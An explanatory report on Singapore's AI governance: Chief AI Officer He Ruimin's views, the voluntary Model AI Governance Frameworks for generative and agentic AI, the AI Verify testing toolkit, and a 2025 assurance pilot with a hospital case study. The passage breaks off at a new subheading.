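# He Ruimin and Singapore's approach to AI governance: voluntary frameworks, testing and trust

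## He Ruimin's role and what he has said about governing AI

He Ruimin (He is the family name) is Singapore's Chief Artificial Intelligence Officer and leads the implementation of the country's National AI Strategy. He has also served on the United Nations' High-Level Advisory Body on AI. Singapore has no general AI statute, and its government relies on guidance, software for testing AI systems, and existing laws. The European Union, by contrast, adopted the AI Act in 2024, a binding regulation that imposes stricter duties on riskier uses of AI.

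AI governance means the rules, standards, practices and institutions that shape how people build and use AI. It includes hard law, which is binding legislation with penalties for breach, and voluntary frameworks, which are guidance that organisations have no legal duty to follow. Both cover developers, who build AI models or systems, and deployers, who use them with customers, staff or the public. For example, a bank that uses another company's chatbot to answer its customers is a deployer.

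A firm commits no offence by ignoring Singapore's guidance on AI, but it can still break an older law with an AI system. At a Fortune (2024) conference, Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development and information, gave the example of the country's law against fake news, which applies whether or not the author used AI.

He Ruimin works at Teo's ministry, the Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI), which makes policy on digital technology. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), an agency under the ministry, developed AI Verify, a testing framework and software toolkit that organisations use to check their AI systems against stated principles. The main guidance for generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or code, is the 2024 Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI.

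The National AI Strategy is a plan for the whole country, and regulation is a small part of it. The first version dates from 2019. Lawrence Wong, now prime minister, launched version 2.0 in December 2023, and Josephine Teo announced an update on 20 May 2026. The ministry's summary, *Update to Singapore's National AI Strategy* (MDDI, 2026), lists ten priorities in areas such as talent, data, computing power and research. A National AI Council under Wong has directed the work since February 2026. In the full document, the Singapore government promises to help 10,000 enterprises use AI in their operations over three years and to train 100,000 workers to apply it in their own fields. It has also committed more than S$1 billion to public AI research and talent between 2025 and 2030. Governance falls mainly under a single heading, "Trusted Environment". So most of He's job is getting people to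 use AI, and most of his public remarks are about that.

### Career and office

Before taking the post, he commanded two navy missile corvettes and worked at the Ministry of Trade and Industry as a research economist and deputy director, according to Coursalytics' *He Ruimin*, an undated biography on a site that lists executive courses. From 2015 to 2018 he was chief adviser to the chief executive of Grab, the Southeast Asian ride-hailing company, where he led the analytics, economics, transport, growth and strategy teams. He later ran Entend.ai, a start-up whose software let users analyse data and automate tasks with instructions in ordinary language. He has a bachelor's degree in electrical engineering and a doctorate in economics, both from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

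He Ruimin was in office by December 2023, when Singapore released its new national AI strategy. *Conference Director* (2023), a notice from the Singapore Conference on AI (SCAI), gives his titles as Chief AI Officer and Deputy Chief Digital Technology Officer. SCAI's later biography, *Ruimin HE* (2025), lists "developing and implementing" the national strategy among his tasks, so he had some part in writing the policy as well as carrying it out.

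He appears still to hold the office. The latest dated listing, the SCAI biography, is from April 2025, but the Singapore Government Directory's undated *National AI Group* page lists him first, as "Government Chief AI Officer". It is unclear whether the addition of "Government" to the title reflects a change in the job. According to a Smart Nation Group recruitment notice, the National AI Group drives the implementation of the strategy with government, industry and research bodies.

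### Shanghai, July 2024

The nearest thing on record to a statement of He's views on governance is a speech he gave in Shanghai on 5 July 2024. The occasion was a forum on the safety of advanced AI during the World AI Conference. The host, Concordia AI (2024), an organisation that works on AI safety in China, condensed the speech into four recommendations for policymakers:

- Approach AI governance with humility, and engage with expert communities.
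- Avoid false choices, such as the one between innovation and regulation.
- Keep up with the technology in order to govern it well.
- Cooperate internationally on safety-testing standards that are interoperable, so that a test in one country means something in another.

These are the host's words. Caixin, a Chinese business outlet, quotes He directly in its report on the same speech, *Everyone Should Have a Say in Making the Rules for AI* (2024). "Policymakers need to humbly adopt a continual learning mindset", He said, and they should "learn from experts from academia and industry". In the reporter's paraphrase, He also wanted policymakers to consult people from all walks of life before creating rules, because misuse of the technology may do harm.

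Little of this is specific to Singapore, and a European official could have made the same four recommendations. In Caixin's account, consultation comes before rules, and He did not specify, at least in the quoted parts, whether the rules should be binding. The second recommendation is the most interesting because it treats the choice between regulation and innovation as a false one. That gives up part of the usual defence of light regulation, which is that strict rules would reduce a country's innovation. But it is not an argument for legislation either, since good regulation that goes together with innovation could be a statute or a testing standard.

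He also joined a panel on safety testing that day, alongside researchers from Chinese institutes and the head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. According to Concordia AI, when the discussion turned to outside evaluators, He explained how Singapore had shared the AI Verify toolkit with industry as open-source software. Wei Kai of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology argued more directly for third-party testers, as a public good that can lower the cost of safety for companies. The panel broadly agreed that existing safety evaluation methods were insufficient and ad hoc. This is significant for any policy that relies on testing, though the summary attributes the view to the group and not to He in particular.

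Five weeks earlier, on 30 May 2024, He had spoken at a dialogue in Singapore with the Chinese business figure Lei Ming. The organiser, Business China, published the host's welcome, *卓越商业领袖对话系列开场致辞* (opening remarks for the Prominent Business Leaders Dialogue Series), but it came before He spoke and does not show what he said.

### The *Ethos* interview and the case of Pair

In January 2025 the civil service journal *Ethos* interviewed He together with Andrea Phua, a senior director in the National AI Group. The interview, *Putting Our Feet to The Fire* (2025), is about how the government itself uses AI rather than how it governs companies. Some of the clearest statements about rules in it are Phua's.

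The interviewer asked He Ruimin how public servants could experiment widely with AI when security policy restricted their apps and internet access. He acknowledged that officers have all sorts of AI apps at home that they cannot use on government systems. But he called wanting a computer that connects to the internet, does everything and is still completely secure "a fundamentally contradictory objective". He therefore thought the government should start smaller experiments early, or allow apps on less secure systems, while work on the harder cases continued, rather than wait for a full solution. He also warned against using the security hurdles as an excuse for making no progress.

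His example was Pair, the government's chatbot tool. When ChatGPT appeared, officers wanted to use it, but security concerns kept them from simply opening it on the public internet. Phua recalled that schools and universities in many countries chose the easy answer and banned it. Instead, technologists at Open Government Products, a government team that builds software, set out to put a "wrapper" around ChatGPT. A wrapper is a program that stands between the user and the model. The officer types into the government's own tool, which passes the text to the model and brings back the answer. Microsoft and OpenAI helped make this possible, and He said this showed that Singapore is "very open to partnering with industry".

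A wrapper lets its owner decide who may log in and what kinds of material they may enter. It does little about the quality of the answers, because the underlying model still belongs to someone else. The government relied on its officers to ensure quality. In the ETHOS interview, Phua described a short list of guidelines for new tools, which required officers to keep systems secure and take responsibility for whatever they wrote or handed in.

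He Ruimin did not go into how the government sorts its risks, but an unsigned companion piece, ETHOS's *AI in the Public Service* (2025), does. It explains that most government tasks are not high-risk, and that the government had cut the IT compliance burden for lower-risk applications. Officers were to handle sensitive content in a separate environment, and critical services would get a more conservative approach. In between is a grey area where each agency's leaders have to judge for themselves. "Apps on less secure systems" is therefore less alarming than it sounds, since those systems are supposed to hold only material whose loss would do limited damage. The grey area is the weak point, because the scheme works only if agency leaders know enough to classify a use correctly. The article acknowledges this and treats a lack of competence as a risk in its own right.

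The Singapore government reported that by May 2026 Pair had reached more than 80% of public officers. Over 73,000 were using it each month, and there were more than 7,700 customised assistants for the work of particular agencies. These figures show that the security rules left room for a popular tool, but not that the balance was right, because the government did not publish matching figures for leaks, wrong answers or bad decisions. The government has since added technical safeguards for public-sector AI systems, including Litmus, which tests a system for safety risks before deployment, and Sentinel, which keeps it within set limits during operation. All public officers are also to take a course in AI literacy. He Ruimin had argued for something similar in *Ethos*, reasoning that the service already teaches some economics to officers who are not economists.

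Another remark in the interview seems to conflict with He's belief in small steps. He said that most public policy is built up incrementally, but with AI, "if you do 80%, nothing happens", and the payoff arrives all at once when talent, data, computing power and useful applications come together. If that is right, a small experiment may show nothing even when the larger project is sound. The two ideas are probably compatible, because a pilot can bring other benefits well before the larger payoff. He valued tools like Pair partly because they "help to shift mental models" and make officers comfortable with the technology.

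Pair is limited evidence of He's views on regulating AI in the wider economy. The government is both the deployer and the employer, and its instructions on IT security bind its staff, whereas a private company can ignore a voluntary framework. The example shows a preference for starting early, at small scale and within a few firm limits. Someone with that preference might favour voluntary frameworks for industry, or might want firm limits there too.

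### Which parts of the policy are his own

"Frameworks and testing before law" is a fair summary of Singapore's policy, but there is little evidence for attributing that policy to He Ruimin, the country's Chief AI Officer.

The sequence of guidance first and legislation later, if at all, comes from the Singapore government. In its 2026 strategy update, the government wrote that it would "not hesitate to regulate or legislate where necessary and effective", but had found it useful to test its assumptions first through voluntary frameworks, training programmes and guidance for particular sectors. It also undertook to assess the need for "horizontal" AI legislation, meaning a law that would apply across all sectors, so whether to pass one was still an open question in 2026. He Ruimin did not set out this sequence in Shanghai or in *Ethos*, and on neither occasion did he comment on the EU AI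 Act or on whether Singapore should pass an AI law of its own.

The best-known description of the policy comes from Gan Kim Yong, the deputy prime minister, rather than from He Ruimin. *Where Is Singapore's AI Regulation* (Harjani, 2025) recounts that Gan spoke at Davos in 2025 of a "very light touch in terms of regulation". The ETHOS article argues that a small country's laws can do only so much about a technology that others largely build and deploy from abroad. He Ruimin may well agree with that argument, but the article names no author, so it can't be attributed to him.

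He Ruimin comes closest to stating the policy himself when he discusses testing. He called for interoperable testing standards and described how Singapore had shared AI Verify, but he did not say that testing should come before legislation. A government can promote tests as a substitute for legislation, as preparation for it, or as the means of enforcing it, and He has not said which he has in mind. His part in developing the strategy is some reason to think that he supports its general line, but it is weak evidence because civil servants routinely carry out policies that they would have drafted differently.

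### The UN advisory body

International rules matter more to a small state if its domestic laws have limited reach, and He Ruimin contributed to the international discussion as a member of the UN's High-Level Advisory Body on AI. Secretary-General António Guterres set up the body in October 2023, with 39 members from governments, companies, universities and civil society. It published its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, in September 2024.

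Two of the report's seven recommendations concerned testing and evidence. One was an international scientific panel on AI, which would publish a yearly survey of the technology's capabilities, opportunities, risks and uncertainties, with shorter studies in between, to give governments a common set of facts before they argued about policy. The other was an AI standards exchange, which would bring together standards organisations, technology companies, civil society and members of the scientific panel. It would keep a register of definitions and of standards for measuring and evaluating AI systems, and identify missing standards. The body did not recommend an international agency with enforcement powers, although it thought governments might need one if the risks became more serious.

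The standards exchange is close to what He had asked for in Shanghai two months earlier. But the report is poor evidence of what any one member wanted, because it was a text all 39 could accept and they did not all think alike. Two other members spoke at the same Shanghai forum. Zhang Linghan, a law professor, pointed out the limits of governing AI by level of risk and described China's approach as based on values, while Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences wanted a central UN office for AI modelled on the EU's, as Concordia AI reported.

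The UN has since acted on part of it. In August 2025 the General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. It scheduled the dialogue's meetings for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. The panel has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity, and it assesses evidence but has no power to regulate. According to The Business Times' *Leslie Teo* page, one member is Leslie Teo, senior director of AI products at AI Singapore, the country's own AI programme. The General Assembly's resolution did not include the standards exchange. Singapore is separately helping to draft a standard for testing generative AI through the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, and its government expects this to be the first global one.

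## The 2024 Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI

Singapore released its first Model AI Governance Framework in Davos on 23 January 2019, for public comment and trial use by companies. The announcement, IMDA's *Singapore releases Asia’s first Model AI Governance Framework* (2019), described it as guidance that private firms could readily apply. The Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC), whose role the law assigns to IMDA, released the second edition, *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020), on 21 January 2020. It had two principles: AI decisions should be explainable, transparent and fair, and AI should put human interests first. Most of the text translated these into company practices, such as deciding who in the firm is responsible for an AI system and how much human involvement a decision needs.

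That edition now applies mainly to traditional AI, meaning models that predict from past data, such as one that scores loan applications. Chatbots brought further problems, including invented facts and copyright disputes. IMDA worked on these with the AI Verify Foundation, which Singapore set up in June 2023 to develop AI Verify as open-source software with companies and other members. The two published a draft for international comment on 16 January 2024, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI* web page. The final text followed on 30 May, according to *Singapore’s Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI* (2024), a briefing the law firm Clyde & Co published the next day.

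The final *Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI* (2024), or the Model Framework, has nine headings, called dimensions. IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation issued it under their own names, and it contains no statement by He Ruimin.

The Model Framework combines advice that a company could act on now with descriptions of what governments, standards bodies or whole industries might do one day, so a company can't comply with it as it would with a checklist. The measures that would cost companies most, such as compensation schemes and compulsory reporting, are nearly all of the second kind.

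### Accountability

The firms behind a chatbot usually include a developer, a deployer and often a cloud company that hosts it, and each can blame another when something goes wrong. The Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI proposes allocating responsibility in advance according to control, so that whichever firm can prevent a harm is responsible for preventing it.

The Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI borrows its method of dividing responsibility from cloud computing, where the provider secures the infrastructure and the customer secures what it runs on top. The division would vary with the type of model. A deployer that uses a closed model through the developer's service can change little about it, while one that downloads an open-weights model, whose trained parameters are public, controls much more. The second deployer should at least get the model from a reputable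 platform to reduce the risk that someone has tampered with it.

The AI Verify Foundation and IMDA want developers to lead this work because they know their models best. But the Model Framework doesn't divide the duties itself, and a footnote leaves the details to be worked out gradually. The developer knows how it trained the model, while the deployer knows who will use it and for what, so neither knows everything needed to apply the principle of control. And if developers draft the terms, a small deployer may have to accept whatever division they offer. The Model Framework also uses "application deployer" for both the firm that builds an application and the firm that offers it to the public, which obscures a likely source of dispute between them.

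The Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI discusses indemnity, a promise to cover someone else's losses, as a response to harm that has already happened. Adobe, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the developers that had begun to cover certain risks, such as third-party copyright claims over their products. The framework describes these companies as implicitly accepting responsibility for their training data and for how people use their models. That reading seems generous, since a promise to cover copyright claims also helps sell software to nervous businesses, and it does nothing for a person who loses money because of a wrong answer.

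The remaining proposals are for governments. The framework suggests they could update liability law so that victims can prove their case more easily, and cites two EU directives, both unfinished at the time, as examples. For cases the law still doesn't cover, it raises the idea of no-fault insurance, which pays the victim regardless of who was to blame, as some American motor policies do. It says only that this deserves further study.

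### Disclosure

The third dimension, trusted development and deployment, covers the safety work that firms do on a model and what they tell others about it. Outsiders know little about how developers make models safe, and even models described as "open-source" often come without their training data or methods.

Developers and deployers should therefore adopt the safety practices that are becoming common in the industry. These include training a model on human feedback, assessing the risks of the particular use, filtering inputs and outputs, and retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system looks up trusted documents before it answers. They should then publish something like the label on a food packet, which might cover:

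- the types of training data and how the developer processed them
- the computing infrastructure used for training and, where possible, its environmental impact
- the tests carried out and their main results
- safety measures
- known risks and limitations
- the intended use
- how the firm will use and protect users' data

Such a label would help a deployer choose between two models, especially the entries on limitations and intended use. Food labels are useful because every packet lists the same items in the same units. But the industry still has to agree on a baseline for AI labels, perhaps with help from governments, and each firm can weigh openness against its trade secrets. Test results are the hardest entry to compare. The AI Verify Foundation and IMDA concede that the two usual methods, standard question sets and deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave, "still fall far short"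 of a robust assessment.

The Model Framework leaves two stronger measures to policymakers. They could set risk thresholds above which a model would face additional oversight, with more disclosure to government, and sector regulators could require minimum accuracy for uses such as medical diagnosis. The framework itself sets neither kind of threshold.

### Incident reporting

The framework's advice on incidents comes from cybersecurity and has two stages. Before any harm occurs, it recommends that developers give outsiders a way to report safety problems, as software companies already do for security flaws. An independent researcher reports a flaw privately, and the company typically gets 90 days to repair it before publishing the flaw and crediting the researcher. The framework also recommends that AI developers monitor their systems so that they notice malfunctions before users do.

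The comparison with software is only partly valid. A programmer can often fix a faulty line of code and check that the fault has gone, but a chatbot's tendency to give bad advice may have no single cause. A developer that has released its model's weights also can't recall the copies.

A firm needs an internal process for reporting and correcting incidents. It might also notify the public and the government, depending on how serious the incident was and how far AI contributed. The framework suggests reporting to a trusted body that shares lessons across the industry, and to the authorities where the law requires it. It does not define a "severe AI incident", although it recognises that the whole scheme depends on the definition, and it offers the EU's 15-day reporting rule only as a reference point. Voluntary guidance is probably weakest here, because a company that reports its failures gets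 bad publicity that a competitor can avoid by keeping quiet.

### The other six dimensions

The framework's data dimension begins with developers' uncertainty about which data they may use. The framework asks regulators to explain how existing privacy law applies to training, and asks developers to label their data consistently and remove inappropriate material. It suggests that governments could also assemble datasets in languages with little digital text. On copyright, it describes the dispute between owners who want payment and developers who argue that training does not infringe. It recommends dialogue between them, and neither permits nor prohibits training on copyrighted work.

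On testing and assurance, the framework advises companies to bring in outside testers as well as testing their own systems, because companies have an interest in the results of their own tests. It also recommends that industry bodies and governments develop common testing methods and, eventually, a system for accrediting testers. Singapore has gone further with this than with most of the framework's other dimensions, through AI Verify and its testing pilots.

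Generative AI creates a new security problem because users can type anything. Conventional defences look for known patterns and work poorly on long, free-form conversations, where an attacker can hide an instruction. The Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI recommends that developers filter out unsafe prompts and consider security at every stage of design. It also calls for forensic tools, not yet invented, to find malicious code inside a model.

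Content provenance concerns deepfakes and other synthetic material. A developer can embed a hidden watermark, or attach a protected record of where an image came from and who edited it. In 2024, only the company that made a watermark could read it, and some online platforms removed the records. The framework therefore asks publishers and platforms to display provenance information, and policymakers to help the public understand it. It adds that technical measures will probably need to be backed by enforcement, but does not propose any.

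The framework is more candid about the problems in safety and alignment research than about those in its other eight dimensions. It acknowledges that existing techniques do not cover every risk and that human ability to control AI systems has to keep up with them, including where the risks are catastrophic. It mainly asks governments and research institutes to spend more on this research and divide the work internationally, which leaves little for an ordinary deployer to do.

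The last dimension, AI for public good, covers digital literacy, help for small businesses, better public services, retraining and energy use. Most of this work falls to governments, though developers should help to measure and reduce their models' carbon footprint. IMDA, the publisher, describes itself as an economic developer and a "social leveller" as well as a regulator, and it included these goals in a document about risk because the framework serves all three roles.

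### A bank's chatbot gives bad advice

Suppose a bank puts a chatbot on its website, using another company's model. A customer asks whether she can withdraw a fixed deposit early without losing the interest. The chatbot wrongly tells her she can, so she withdraws the money and loses several hundred dollars.

Under the Model Framework, the developer should have told the bank what the model was for, how it had performed in tests and that it sometimes generates false information. The bank should have assessed the risk of using it for questions about money. It could then have connected the chatbot to its current terms and conditions, tested it on real questions about deposits, and blocked any questions it handled badly or passed them to staff. An outside tester could have checked the results. The two firms should have agreed beforehand who would handle each kind of failure. Once the complaint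 arrived, the bank should have corrected the fault, looked for other customers who had received the same wrong answer, and told the developer if the model had caused it.

The Model Framework creates no legal duties, so neither firm would have broken its rules by doing none of this. It also gives the customer no right to compensation. The indemnities that developers had begun to offer for copyright claims would not help her, and the no-fault insurance is only an idea.

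She would have to rely on the general law, perhaps by arguing that the bank had broken its contract or acted negligently. The Model Framework does not settle whether she would win. The PDPC had left legal liability outside the scope of the 2020 edition too, but it stated that organisations remain responsible for the quality and safety of their services whether or not they use AI, and that adopting the guidance does not excuse them from existing law. A court might conceivably consult published guidance to decide what a careful bank would have done, which would give voluntary guidance some indirect force.

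The bank also has a regulator, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), which is the country's central bank. ETHOS's *Governing AI* (2025), an official essay on Singapore's approach, cites MAS's principles on fairness and accountability among the guidance that sector regulators have issued alongside the general frameworks. MAS went further on 7 October 2026 with guidelines on AI risk for all financial institutions. CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) explains that an institution is accountable for the AI in its services even when a third party developed or runs it, so the bank could not defend itself to MAS by blaming the model.

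These guidelines are supervisory expectations rather than a statute, and they do not take effect until 7 October 2027, according to Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026). Institutions may phase them in and adapt them to their level of risk. The guidelines apply to the bank but not directly to its technology suppliers, so the bank would have to write the requirements into its contract with a supplier. Even so, a bank has much stronger reasons to take care than a furniture shop that uses the same chatbot but has no sector regulator.

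### From chatbots to agents

The risks are greater if the chatbot can move the deposit itself. An AI agent plans and carries out a series of steps towards a goal, using tools such as a web browser, a database or a payment system. Josephine Teo announced guidance for such systems in Davos on 22 January 2026, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) is for organisations that deploy agents, whether built or bought. It is more like a manual than the 2024 framework is, and a firm can act on most of it without waiting for anyone else.

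IMDA recommends limiting both what an agent can do and how freely it decides when and how to do it. An agent should have only the tools and data its task requires, and should follow a set procedure where one exists. Agents should do risky work, such as running code, in a closed environment, and staff need a way to take a malfunctioning agent offline. Each agent should also have its own identity, linked to a person, a department or a supervising agent, so that the firm can trace its actions. Users should generally not be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves. IMDA acknowledges that current identity systems don't work well when one agent serves several people or creates other agents.

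The bank could therefore let its agent read the customer's account but not other people's, and stop it from closing a deposit until she had seen the cost and approved it.

IMDA is firmer on responsibility than it was in 2024, holding that the organisations that deploy agents and the people who oversee them remain accountable for what the agents do. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* (2026) confirms that compliance is voluntary but that organisations are still legally accountable for their agents. If a supplier's product lacks adequate logs or access controls, the deployer should find another or give the agent less to do.

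People can't watch every step an agent takes, so IMDA recommends human approval before high-stakes or irreversible actions, such as payments and permanent deletions, and when an agent behaves unusually. The danger is automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much because it has usually been right. An employee who approves two hundred requests a day may stop reading them. Requests should be short and clear, and firms should audit whether human approval remains effective.

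IMDA updated the text on 20 May 2026. According to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the new version suggests measuring how often reviewers overrule an agent and how quickly they respond. It also separates the duties of companies that provide agent platforms from those of companies that build systems or applications, and adds a warning that staff may forget how to do critical work by hand if agents take over entry-level tasks.

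The update came with more than ten case studies, several of which appear in Rajah & Tann's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI Updated with Case Studies* (2026). Dayos, a Singapore automation company, has an agent for internal IT requests. It resets passwords on its own, subject to later audit, and proposes fixes for more serious faults but needs a person's approval to apply them. It can't change anyone's access permissions. Tencent's coding agent asks before it edits files or runs commands, and explains complicated commands in plain English. GovTech, the agency that builds Singapore's digital government services, first gave coding agents only to its own staff, on low-risk systems and without external tools, while it built the monitoring for a wider release.

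These cases make the advice much easier to picture. However, Rajah & Tann's account describes how organisations designed their controls and gives no measured reduction in errors. The account is also not independent, since one of the law firm's partners contributed to the update. Finance may get more specific rules, as MAS plans to consult the sector in 2027 on further guidance for agents (Tan, 2026, *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*).

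### How many firms follow the frameworks

Voluntary guidance can reduce harm only if firms follow it, so uptake is the first test of Singapore's method, but there is very little evidence on it. A year after the first framework's launch, IMDA's *Singapore and World Economic Forum driving AI Adoption and Innovation* (2020) counted "over fifteen organisations" that had adopted it or aligned their practices with it. They included DBS, HSBC, Mastercard and Visa, some smaller technology firms and a polytechnic. Large financial companies already have compliance departments and regulators, so one would expect to find them on such a list.

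There appears to be no published count of organisations using the 2024 framework or the one on agents. More than 60 organisations contributed to a self-assessment guide that accompanied the 2020 edition, and the 2024 text acknowledges comments from dozens of companies, including Google, OpenAI and Singapore Airlines, but these figures don't measure uptake. A company may comment on a draft because it plans to follow it or because it wants the final version to be less demanding.

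A count would also need to define what it means to follow the frameworks. The PDPC told organisations in 2020 that they might not find every element relevant, and the 2024 text is looser still, so a firm could adopt one convenient practice and describe itself as aligned. A survey asking deployers which measures they had in place, and whether they had introduced them because of the guidance, would be more informative than a list of supporters. Without such a survey, it is impossible to tell whether the frameworks have changed what most companies do or mainly describe what careful companies already did.

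## How AI Verify tests AI systems and what the results show

IMDA built AI Verify so that firms could support their claims about an AI system with evidence. The first version came out in May 2022 and combined a testing framework, which is a long questionnaire about how a firm built and manages a system, with a software toolkit that runs tests on the model itself.

### From questionnaire to report

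A bank using AI Verify to check a model that decides loan applications would start by laying out the final report, either page by page or from a template. The layout determines which questions the bank has to answer and which files the toolkit needs, according to the AI Verify Foundation's guide to the software.

The bank then works through the process checks, which fall under 11 principles: transparency, explainability, reproducibility, safety, security, robustness, fairness, data governance, accountability, human oversight, and social and environmental well-being. Each check names an outcome, a process for reaching it, and evidence that the process exists. Under transparency, one outcome is that customers can easily find out what the system is for and what its limits are. The process is to write a policy on communicating with consumers, and the evidence is the policy document, which doesn't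 show whether staff follow it. The web page for the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework* currently lists 106 checks, including 17 on safety and only one on explainability.

AI Verify's technical tests cover only three of its principles, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *AIVT 2.0 Features*. Fairness tests compare results between groups of people, explainability tests estimate which inputs drove a decision, and robustness tests check whether the model still works when its inputs are slightly distorted. The firm loads the model, a set of test cases and the correct answers. The toolkit then runs the cases through the model and examines the outputs, without inspecting the model's inner workings. For the other eight principles, including safety and security, AI Verify relies on the firm's own answers.

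Finally, the toolkit combines the answers and test results in a report, which the bank can show to customers, business partners or a regulator. The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Sample Report* bars firms that alter their reports from calling them AI Verify Reports.

### A fairness test with invented numbers

Suppose the bank tests its model on 200 past borrowers, 100 from each of two groups, and already knows who repaid. The numbers in this example are invented.

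| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowers who repaid | 80 | 50 |
| Repaid, but the model rejects them | 8 (10%) | 10 (20%) |
| Borrowers who defaulted | 20 | 50 |
| Defaulted, but the model approves them | 7 (35%) | 5 (10%) |
| Correct decisions | 85% | 85% |
| Share the model approves | 79% | 45% |

The model predicts correctly for 85% of the people in each group, so a bank that compared only overall accuracy would find no gap. But it wrongly rejects 10% of the reliable borrowers in group A and 20% of those in group B. Approval rates differ by 34 percentage points, though part of that reflects the groups' different repayment records. With groups this small, the 10-point gap in wrongful rejections could be due to chance, and a real test would need many more records.

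The bank has to decide which gap matters, a judgement about both lending and the law. AI Verify's process checks cover whether a firm has a strategy for choosing its fairness measures and has decided which characteristics, such as sex or race, to treat as sensitive, but they leave both choices to the firm.

AI Verify has no pass mark either. *Singapore's Approach to AI Governance*, a set of official slides from late 2023, explains that the toolkit lets organisations demonstrate their own claims about a system but does not certify that the system meets a standard. The bank's invented results would count against a claim that its rates of wrongful rejection differed by no more than five points, but would support a claim of equal accuracy alone. Readers of a report therefore need to know what the firm claimed before they can interpret its scores. Outside auditors can also use the toolkit and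 could build a certification scheme on it, but Singapore does not require one, whereas the EU AI Act makes conformity assessment compulsory for high-risk systems.

### Adding tests for generative AI

The original toolkit could test common models that use tables of data or images to sort cases into categories or predict a number, but it could not test chatbots. A loan decision in the test data is either right or wrong, while a chatbot can answer the same question in many acceptable ways and many unacceptable ways that nobody thought to list.

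The AI Verify Foundation released Project Moonshot, a separate toolkit for applications built on large language models, in May 2024. It runs two kinds of test, benchmarks and red-teaming. Benchmarks are fixed sets of questions. The foundation's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives the example of a true-or-false question that wrongly describes nasi lemak, a coconut rice dish, as Indian food with braised chicken. A model trained mostly on American text might well get that wrong. In red-teaming, testers try to make the system misbehave.

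IMDA's Starter Kit gives firms guidance on which of these tests to run and how to interpret the results. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?*, the May 2025 draft covered four risks: made-up facts, undesirable content, data leaks, and prompts designed to defeat the safeguards. The final version, published in January 2026, also covers bias in decisions. It recommends that firms report the statistical uncertainty in their scores and read through the failures individually, since two systems with the same score may fail in very different ways. Moonshot includes the kit's main benchmarks. In May 2025, IMDA also revised the process-check questionnaire to cover generative AI as well.

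### Who runs the AI Verify Foundation

The Foundation is a non-profit subsidiary of IMDA. It launched in June 2023 and had more than 100 members within five months. Its premier members, the top tier, are AWS (Amazon's cloud business), Dell, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Red Hat, Resaro, Salesforce and IMDA itself. They help set the Foundation's strategy and its plans for developing AI Verify.

This is an obvious conflict of interest, because Google and Microsoft sell AI models and help to steer the body that develops tests for them. They could favour tests on which their own products do well, or never develop tests that might expose their products' weaknesses. Resaro's position is even more delicate, because it sells testing services and in October 2026 became one of the first firms the Foundation accredited as testers.

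The AI Verify Foundation says "We cannot develop AI testing alone", because the science is young and has large gaps. According to the official slides, the expertise to evaluate generative models is mostly in the companies that develop them and in research labs. A government that excluded those companies would probably write worse tests. The code is also open, under a licence that lets anyone inspect, change or add to it.

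Open code is a good safeguard against rigged tests, since a rival or an academic could find the flaw and publish it. It does less to guard against missing tests, because the code doesn't show what was left out. The tests have no pass mark, which lowers the stakes because no company can win a certificate by bending them. Accreditation raises the stakes for testing firms, which gain customers from it. There is no sign that Resaro got special treatment, but the Foundation would be in a stronger position if it published a rule on how it handles applications from its own premier members.

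### The 2025 pilot

In February 2025, IMDA and the Foundation launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot to find out how testing works on generative AI in real use. Assurance is evidence, often from an independent tester, that a system behaves as claimed. The pilot paired 17 organisations that deployed or supplied applications with 16 specialist testing firms. About half of the 33 participants were based in Singapore, and the rest were in eight other places, including the United States, Britain and Germany.

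Each application had to use a large language model or something similar, and had to be live or being prepared to go live. An outside firm had to test the whole application, not just the model inside it. Twelve of the applications were for an organisation's own staff and five were for the public. Most testers ran a few hundred test cases, and many pairs needed 50 to 100 hours over two to four weeks.

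The AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) makes clear that IMDA and the Foundation did not ask to see the test results. This probably made it easier to recruit participants, because few hospitals or banks want a government agency to have a record of their chatbots' mistakes. But it also meant that the pilot produced evidence about how to test, and almost none about how safe the 17 applications were.

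#### Right advice from wrong facts

Changi General Hospital, a large public hospital, had an application that summarised reports on colonoscopies and on the tissue samples taken during them. The application picked out eight key facts, such as the number and size of the polyps, and recommended follow-up based on American guidelines. It ran on Pair, the government's chatbot tool, using a version of Anthropic's Claude model. The hospital hoped eventually to use it at scale without a person checking every summary, so it needed an automatic score it could trust. The hospital had been using an off-the-shelf measure of summary quality.

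The consulting firm SoftServe replaced that single score with two comparisons, described in the AI Verify Foundation's *CGH x Softserve* (2025). Doctors and other experts had worked out the correct facts and recommendation for about 100 anonymised past reports. SoftServe first compared the application's eight facts with the experts' facts, then its recommendation with theirs. It also wrote the guidelines as a computer program to check whether a recommendation followed from the facts.

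In some cases the application got a fact wrong but still gave the right recommendation, because several criteria can lead to the same advice. Testing only the final advice would have counted these cases as successes, even though the same mistake might have changed the advice for another patient. The testers also found that extracting the facts one at a time seemed to be much more accurate than asking for all eight at once, which was a practical change the hospital could make.

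The test was also flawed because the program had left out some unusual cases in the guidelines. The hospital and SoftServe kept the scores confidential, so outsiders can learn from the method but can't tell how often the application was wrong.

#### What makes testing hard

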